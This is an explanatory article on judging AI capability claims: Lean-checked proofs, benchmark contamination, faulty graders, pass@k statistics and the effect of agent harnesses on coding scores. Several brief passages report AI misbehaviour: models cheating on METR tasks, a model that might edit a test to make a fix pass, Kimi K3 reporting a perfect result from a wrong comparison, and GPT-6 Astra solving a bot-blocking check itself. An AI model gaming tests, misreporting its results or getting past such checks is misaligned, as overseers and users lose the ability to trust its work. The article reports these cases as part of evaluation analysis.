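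Readers still have to check that the theorem in the Lean code is the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless author might state it for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and that version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass.

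The mistake in that example would block the proof, but code is more misleading when it proves something true but smaller than the paper's main theorem. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "45% with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

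An expert can compare the two statements quickly when the Lean version is short, but a long one can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, had its AI system prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. Confirming that the Lean statement is the intended one would mean reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

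OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Three withdrawals are hardly a sign of fakery, but the papers without Lean code deserve the caution that mathematicians apply to any new preprint.

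The sceptic Gary Marcus objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had described neither its procedure nor the model's architecture and training, and that "we know nothing about the failure rate". The last point was mistaken, because OpenAI had said that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. So the model produced something worth posting on about 9% of them, and a full solution on about 6%. Leech and colleagues call the 9% rate "insanely impressive", but note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

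The 4,000 also affects the cost per result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000. But if each unsuccessful problem used as much computing as each successful one, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 problems to get one publishable result. Each success would then cost about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for an open problem in mathematics.

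Marcus was right that OpenAI disclosed little about its methods. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning on them. The zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure, and probably took far more than three hours of computing. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment until OpenAI releases the model, which it says it is working towards.

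Even so, it is hard to see how hidden human help could account for the results. Nate's contractors could do the app's job because anyone can fill in a checkout page, but no group of mathematicians could have secretly supplied solutions to hundreds of problems that their whole profession had failed to solve. OpenAI's staff may have given the model more help than the announcement suggests, but the mathematics must have come largely from the AI. Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof are worried about some of the plans for using such systems, but they write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

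It isn't clear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics, and Marcus has a stronger point here. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might depend on computers being able to check proofs. A model can get quick and reliable feedback in mathematics, but not in most other work.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

Four questions separate these cases better than the size of the claim does.

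| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | Somebody else, in advance. Valsorda announced the bounty three years before Claude found the answer. | The company, after seeing which attempts had worked |
| How many attempts failed? | A total that includes the failures, such as OpenAI's 4,000 problems | A selection of successes with no total |
| What help did the system get? | The prompts, the hours of human work and any outside software | A rate that leaves some of the helpers out, such as Presto's |
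| Can a stranger rerun it? | Yes, as with the seeds and the Lean proofs | Only insiders can see the evidence, as with Nate's dashboard |

How much each question matters depends on the claim. A proof is just as correct if a thousand earlier attempts failed, so the second question has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how likely the system is to solve the next problem and how much that will cost.

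Rerunning a result can also take more computing power than the checker has. After Anthropic put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author told Anthropic that they couldn't endorse the proof until the code had compiled. Anthropic then lent access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Lending the machine suggests that Anthropic expected the check to succeed.

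Most launch-day claims are convincing in some ways and not in others. Stripe's one-day code migration is more credible because the job came from a customer's own codebase. But the engineers' hours are missing, and an outsider would need access to Stripe's private code to test the claim, so readers can't work out what the same job would take at another company.

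## What a benchmark score in an announcement does and does not show

A benchmark score should be harder to stage than a demonstration, because the company doesn't choose the individual tasks and failures count towards the total. But an accurate score can still mislead. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure of progress in AI coding for a long time.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report or request about one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a grading program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The second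 set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts only if it passes every test, so a score of 80% means that 400 patches did.

The score also depends on the set-up used to test the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent runs, shows that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the harness, testing environments and token limits were upgraded.

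### How many attempts the score allows

Pass@1 is the chance that a system solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a system has a 30% chance of solving each benchmark problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. A company could truthfully report either 30% or 97% for the same system, depending on how many attempts it allowed.

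A pass@1 score isn't enough to calculate pass@10, because tasks differ in difficulty. A system that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven scores 30% on both. Evaluators therefore run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) gives the formula for one task as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

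Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts is correct. That is reasonable when answers are easy to check, as Lean proofs are, but it overstates how useful the system is when a person has to read ten patches to find the good one.

Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the opposite measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Suppose an agent solves a task in three trials out of five. All ten ways to pick three of those trials include at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%, but only one consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%. The gap can be large for strong models too. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which used 17 tasks with five trials each, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3. Snorkel AI (2026) shows pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 side by side on the leaderboard of its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench,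 a good practice that few launch posts follow.

The same arithmetic applies within one long job. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all the steps of a ten-step job right about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). To finish 90% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time. These figures assume that one mistake ruins the job, but agents often notice their mistakes, as the one in the invoice example did after a test failed. If the 95% agent fixed half of its mistakes, it would finish about 78% of the jobs.

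Models can be unreliable even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. One of the weaker models scored 18.6% by that standard, but almost 99% when one success in four was enough.

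Part of the drop for the best models is arithmetic, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, will all be right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the exam measures how well models read pictures more than how well they read code.

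### How many tasks the score is based on

If a system solves 3 tasks out of 10, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be between about 11% and 60% (the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples). With 30 successes in 100, the range is 22% to 40%, and with 150 in 500 it is 26% to 34%. A two-point lead on a 500-task benchmark may therefore be luck, although a comparison is more precise when both systems attempt the same tasks.

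A score from only a few tasks can be a poor guide to performance on others, even when each task is run many times. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies, which makes it unlikely that a model saw the solutions in training. Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first with 38.8%. The benchmark's 640 scored runs cover eight combinations of model and harness, so each combination had 80 runs, and 38.8% is 31 of them. Those 80 runs covered only ten tasks, with eight runs at each. The repeats show how consistently an agent handles those ten tasks, but its score on another ten could easily be quite different.

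### Leaked answers, faulty graders and tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified was always at risk because its tasks come from public code of the kind that AI companies train on. One task, from the Django project, needs a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 still mentioned the setting in its written reasoning and placed it at about Django version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce details of the original human fix, in some cases word for word.

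OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This conclusion goes further than the transcripts, which prove that the models remembered some tasks but not how much of any score came from memory. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a rough measure for two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Riddell, Ni and Cohan found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the examples most like the training data and those least like it. This gap may overstate the effect of memory, since very common problems may be easier.

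Faulty graders can raise or lower a score. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

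That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all 362 unaudited tasks are sound. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%. A system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Yet Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark in June with 95.0%, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that Vals AI, an outside testing company, got the same figure. To score that high, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but the obvious alternative is that it had seen the answers. Vals AI's rerun rules out a made-up score but doesn't show whether Fable 5 had seen the answers.

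In February OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation, five months after making it by Ganhotra's count. Some of these flaws made the benchmark too easy. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

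A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. On SvelteBench, which tests whether models can write code for the web framework Svelte, 31 models share first place with 100%. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, ties with GPT-6 Astra and ranks above the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, which is in 71st place with 93.3%. The scores show that all these models can write basic Svelte code, but the ranking doesn't help anyone choose between them.

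Benchmark developers respond by making harder versions. In July the best score that Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, reported on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 86.9%. By late November the benchmark had reached version 4.1, and the best score in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) was 65.8%. Someone who overlooked the version numbers might think that AI had become worse at coding. SWE-bench Verified is missing from Cognition's table, which has these results for five newer benchmarks:

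| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon | SWE-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 41.3 |
| ProgramBench | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 58.1 | 54.9 |

In the full table of eight models, GPT-6.2 Sol comes first on ProgramBench and last on SWE-Atlas QA. A company can therefore greatly change how its model appears to rank by choosing which benchmarks to print, even if every number is right. Cognition, which sells SWE-2.1, printed a table in which SWE-2.1 never comes first, even on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark.

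### Whether people would accept the work

Tests check only what someone thought to test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush examined whether project maintainers would accept patches that had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the official code.) The Decoder covered the study under the headline *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

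Four maintainers recruited from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Nobody told them which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

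The maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But they also found patches that had passed every test yet broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects. Better prompting might have prevented many of the complaints about style. However, METR made acceptance easier in one respect by telling maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests. All five models are more than a year old, and the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance may be smaller now. The evidence that it was growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers kept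 only models that had been the best available at release.

Newer results suggest that the distinction still matters. Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate, for code that works, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also takes design quality into account. According to *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead on the basic rate in July, with 56.8% to Fable 5's 46.5%, but Fable 5 was clearly ahead on the tasteful rate, with 29.1% to GPT-5.5's 15.9%.

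### Who ran the test

The source of a score matters as well. The main arrangements differ in how much they leave under the company's control.

| Arrangement | Example | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs its own private test | OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)" | The tasks, the runs and what it publishes |
| The company runs a public test | Most scores in launch posts | The set-up and which scores it prints |
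| An outside group runs a test that the company commissions or makes possible | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Early access, confidential information and sometimes the final text |
| An outside group tests a public model and publishes freely | Vals AI's rerun for Fable 5 | Very little |

Private tests deserve the least weight. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, its internal benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains. Ganhotra wants every score, including those from internal benchmarks, to come with a record of how people checked the tasks, what they removed and what they did about leaks.

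A company's own test is more convincing when the result is awkward for the company. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model leads Google's test, Humanity's First Exam, with 92.4%. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified is a mixed case. Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, which gave OpenAI a reason to discredit it. But OpenAI had also created the benchmark, and it published evidence of contamination in its own model.

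METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, begins with a note on independence, disclosing that METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged that further development over the next six months would pose a low risk of an AI takeover.

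The approval requirement is a poor reason to doubt the time horizon. METR chose the tasks and ran the model itself. Its informal understanding with OpenAI was that the review would look for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on access that is now public. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would have wanted a longer time horizon, to help sell the model, or a shorter one, to help show that it is safe. METR also reported the judgment calls that affected the estimate. For example, it counted 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model had cheated, which lowered the estimate by about an hour.

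There is more reason to doubt the conclusion on risk. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, including that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. METR also had little time. It collected its main results after OpenAI warned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version under test, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

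METR acknowledges that OpenAI would also have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A favourable report is weaker evidence under these terms, because OpenAI could have blocked unfavourable conclusions that relied on such information.

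## What an agent harness does and how much it changes the score

Coding scores in announcements come from a model running in a harness, which is the software around the model. Some engineers now say the harness matters more than the model. If they are right, a company could announce a large improvement in its model when it had mostly improved the harness.

A harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, which researchers often use as a baseline, is a loop of about 100 lines of code with a single tool for running commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, notes that mini-SWE-agent's results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. These results are self-reported and come from different models and dates. The larger harnesses have many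 more parts, most of which guard against a particular kind of failure.

### Instructions, tools and memory

The harness starts each call with standing instructions, such as which folder to work in and not to change the tests. Without them, a model might "fix" a bug by editing the test that exposed it. The instructions and the descriptions of the tools together take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code, according to Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

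Tool definitions tell the model which actions it can request and how to word the request. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents and found that each had between 0 and 37 tools. Aider, which has none, relies on the user to find the right files. More tools aren't always better. When the web company Vercel cut one agent from 15 tools to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

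The edit format is the form in which a model must write changes to a file, and a bad one can hide most of the model's ability. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant harness, to run the Chinese model GLM 5.1 on 350 bug reports. In the cruder set-up, the model had to type out the finished patch itself and solved only 19.3% of the tasks, mainly because one wrong line number can make a whole patch unusable. When the model could edit the files directly and other software generated the patch, it solved 71.2%. The better set-up also differed in a few other ways, but the model was the same.

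A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness has to help it find the relevant parts of a large codebase. None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied searches code by meaning, a common technique in other AI products. The harnesses rely on ordinary text search, file names and automatically loaded instruction files.

The history of a long job can exceed the model's context window, and many harnesses then compress it. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context on 11 of 45 hard tasks, though the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the openJiuwen harness compressed about 834,000 tokens of history to 7,800. The summary kept the location of the finished work, the scores measured so far and the alternatives the model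 had rejected, so the model could continue without repeating work.

Memory carries information from one session to the next. In Codex, for example, the agent keeps its own notes, so a user may not have to explain the same project again each session. Such notes can help little on a benchmark that starts each task afresh, unless the developers filled them in beforehand.

### Errors, tests and the decision to stop

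Models are good at repairing their own mistakes if the harness shows them what went wrong. Li and colleagues looked at 192 failure signals on hard command-line tasks, and the model responded to 180 of them on its own. The harness mattered more for getting a usable signal to the model than for getting the model to respond.

In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In two harnesses, it wrote a script that left the image editor waiting forever. Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, had no default time limit on commands, so the model received no response and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output. OpenJiuwen cut the command off after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then found that its script had no command to quit the editor, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes.

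Self-testing doesn't reliably catch a model's mistakes. Rombaut cites an experiment in which instructions to write more or fewer tests changed the results by at most 2.6 percentage points. A model can also choose the wrong test. Kimi K3 had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared one frame of its output with a different frame from its own model, found no mismatch and reported a perfect result. When OpenJiuwen prompted it to check again, it repeated the comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

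Good tests are especially valuable when a harness makes several attempts and selects one. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, and the harness submits the first of up to three attempts that passes its own tests. If the tests pass every correct answer and reject every wrong one, the success rate rises from 40% to 78%. If they reject only half of the wrong ones, it rises to 56%. Some harnesses also explore a branching tree of partial solutions.

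Helper agents are extra copies of a model that take on part of a job, which keeps the main agent's history short. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a helper that only searches code raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. The gain and the cost can both be larger on open-ended work. Gertler and colleagues describe a model that produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9 on its own, and a working one in 6 hours for $200 with several agents.

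Stopping a run too early leaves work unfinished, and letting it go on too long wastes money. OpenHands, another open-source harness, ends a run after repeated identical failures. This saved tokens but ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs when the model kept leaving out a required part of an edit request. A rule that keeps the model going can raise the score for a bad reason. On a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a test meant to keep bots out and asked the user to complete it. OpenJiuwen sent its generic message to continue, so the model solved the test itself and got full marks. It scored zero in the two harnesses that accepted its request for help.

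### Large effects, mostly on older models

The best-known evidence that harnesses matter comes from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues point out that the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness. Changing the harness therefore raised one model's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six.

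*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work from a real iPhone app and found an even larger ratio between harnesses. Opus 4.5 solved 2% of the tasks in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 12% in Cursor, a commercial one. But there were only 50 tasks, so the sixfold difference is one success against six. If the two harnesses were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

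The June version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested five harnesses with two models. Scores varied by 27.4 points across the harnesses with Qwen 3.6-flash, a small, cheap model, but by only 12.5 points with GLM 5.1. The paper reported the larger figure as the effect of harness choice and 29.4 points, the spread of nine models in one harness, as the effect of model choice, which makes the two effects look almost equal. In a revised version, Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses three times each. The spread was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the newest model they tested.

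*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases in which the same model ran in two harnesses and reports a median gap of 16 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier. For some benchmarks, Donahue took the highest and lowest scores on record for each model, which is bound to give a large gap. Donahue also argues that investors have put too little money into harness companies, so the article isn't a disinterested source.

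### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models under standard conditions, first reported a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that the model did much better in Claude Code, and the team checked his claim. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the team published in December 2025, reports a score of 78% for the same model in Claude Code.

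Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. The team had allowed for small variations in the expected answers, but sometimes so little that a rounding difference counted as an error. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid readings of them. After checking by hand, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks, and it removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. These changes raised the score again, to 95%. Nobody had noticed the mistakes when the best agents scored around 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

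The first published figure, 42%, was less than half of what the model could score, even though an independent team had produced it in good faith. A sceptic who compared Anthropic's claims with that figure would have accused the company of exaggerating, although the main problem was the test.

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1, which is slightly older than Sonnet 4.5, scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The team wasn't sure why, but suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

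### Small effects on success, large effects on cost

Other studies from 2026 found that the choice of harness affected token use much more than the success rate. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

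*Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) found that model choice moved the score on Agents' Last Exam by 18.0 points, while harness choice moved it by only 5 to 6. The test has about 150 professional tasks that can take hours. The paper also tested a version of OpenClaw stripped down to a core loop, which was about as accurate as the full version, cost 41% less and took 60% less time. The strongest model in that comparison was GPT-5.5. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, similarly found that popular coding harnesses affected success less than expected, but that the choice of harness and model could double the cost of a solved task from $0.35 to $0.70.

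An agent's score can vary even when the setup stays the same, which weakens most of these studies. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore compared the effect of switching harness with that of rerunning the same one, using seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. In a typical comparison on 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning, while switching model changed 26%.

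There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long response was cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks, it scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses. These results may understate what a harness can do, because SWE-bench Verified is nearly saturated and models have seen some of its answers, which they can recall without much help from a harness.

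### Results for the newest models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of late-2026 models, uses everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. It ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks in November, with nine attempts at each task for almost every pairing of model and harness. The average score across models ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% depending on the harness, while the average across harnesses ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% depending on the model. Differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and differences between harnesses for 0.36%. The rest came from particular pairings and from chance.

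Some individual effects are larger than those averages suggest. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.0% in Pi and 63.0% in Claude Code. Either model's developer could therefore claim to beat the other by choosing which harness to report.

Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first of the five harnesses by a hundredth of a point. A better reason for caution about the ranking is that it depends on fine details of the grading. In 531 attempts at the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue 522 times but passed only 152 times, mostly because they hadn't named the files they relied on. When Koc and colleagues dropped the rules about naming sources and handling outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

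Li and colleagues found a larger reversal in October on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In Pi, Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. They ran each combination only once, so Opus 5's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but its 19-task deficit in Pi is too large for that. The deficit is partly explained by Pi having no time limit on commands. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands. Across all the models and two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi hung on a command that never returned. In ShellBench, which used a newer version of Pi and much shorter tasks, Fable 5.2 did about as well in Pi as it did on average.

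The harness had a smaller effect on web design. *RefCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2, 51.3 and 53.0 in three harnesses on a sample of 32 tasks, and that the model scored higher than Kimi K3 in all three harnesses.

### Why the studies disagree

The largest gaps usually involve a harness that was poor or unsuited to the task. Of Donahue's comparisons, 36 tested a harness built for the kind of task against a generic one, and the specialised harness scored higher in 34 of them. GPT-4o scored 21.5% on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent and 6.7% with a general-purpose harness, but for Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent was the weak baseline. Studies that compare only popular, well-maintained harnesses tend to find small differences.

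How much the harness matters also depends on the task. A typical bug fix takes a model a limited number of steps and gives clear feedback, so a simple loop is often enough. A command-line task that can run for eight hours offers many more chances for a command to hang or the history to overflow.

Some comparisons also give one harness more tokens than another. In the SWE-Bench Mobile comparison that found a sixfold gap, the agents did not have equal computing budgets. A harness that uses more tokens can make extra attempts at a task. GPT-6 Astra solved 62.5% of ShellBench tasks on a single try and 75.1% at least once in three tries. That gain is larger than the gap between its best and worst harnesses, although a real product would need a way to identify the correct attempt to benefit. But a more expensive harness doesn't always score higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of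 the tasks in Pi at $4.66 each and 52% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 each.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models need less help from a harness. The results from *Claw-SWE-Bench* are consistent with that idea, but on CORE-Bench the stronger model gained most from a better harness. Donahue found no sign that the harness's effect shrinks as models improve.

A harness can also raise a score by leaking the answers. Huang and Sun cite an audit of the ForgeCode harness in which replacing the tainted runs with clean ones lowered the score from 81.8% to 71.7%. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from the internet in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the connection.

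### Models trained in their maker's own harness

AI companies train their models to use particular tools, so a model may work best in the harness it was trained in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model received further training in different harnesses. It gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in its own maker's harness, Qwen Code, presumably because it had already learned to use that one. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran every model in OpenCode so that Claude and GPT models wouldn't have the advantage of a familiar harness.

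The newest models seem to gain little from running in their own developer's harness. Of the harnesses Li and colleagues tried, Claude Code was the best for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. In ShellBench, Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Hermes, an open-source harness, than in Claude Code.

A model can lose more points in a rival's harness. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7 and 8 points below their averages, and OpenAI's models made more than twice as many tool calls as usual. A company that tests every model in its own harness may make its rivals' models look worse than they are, even if it believes the comparison is fair.

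### Does the harness matter more than the model?

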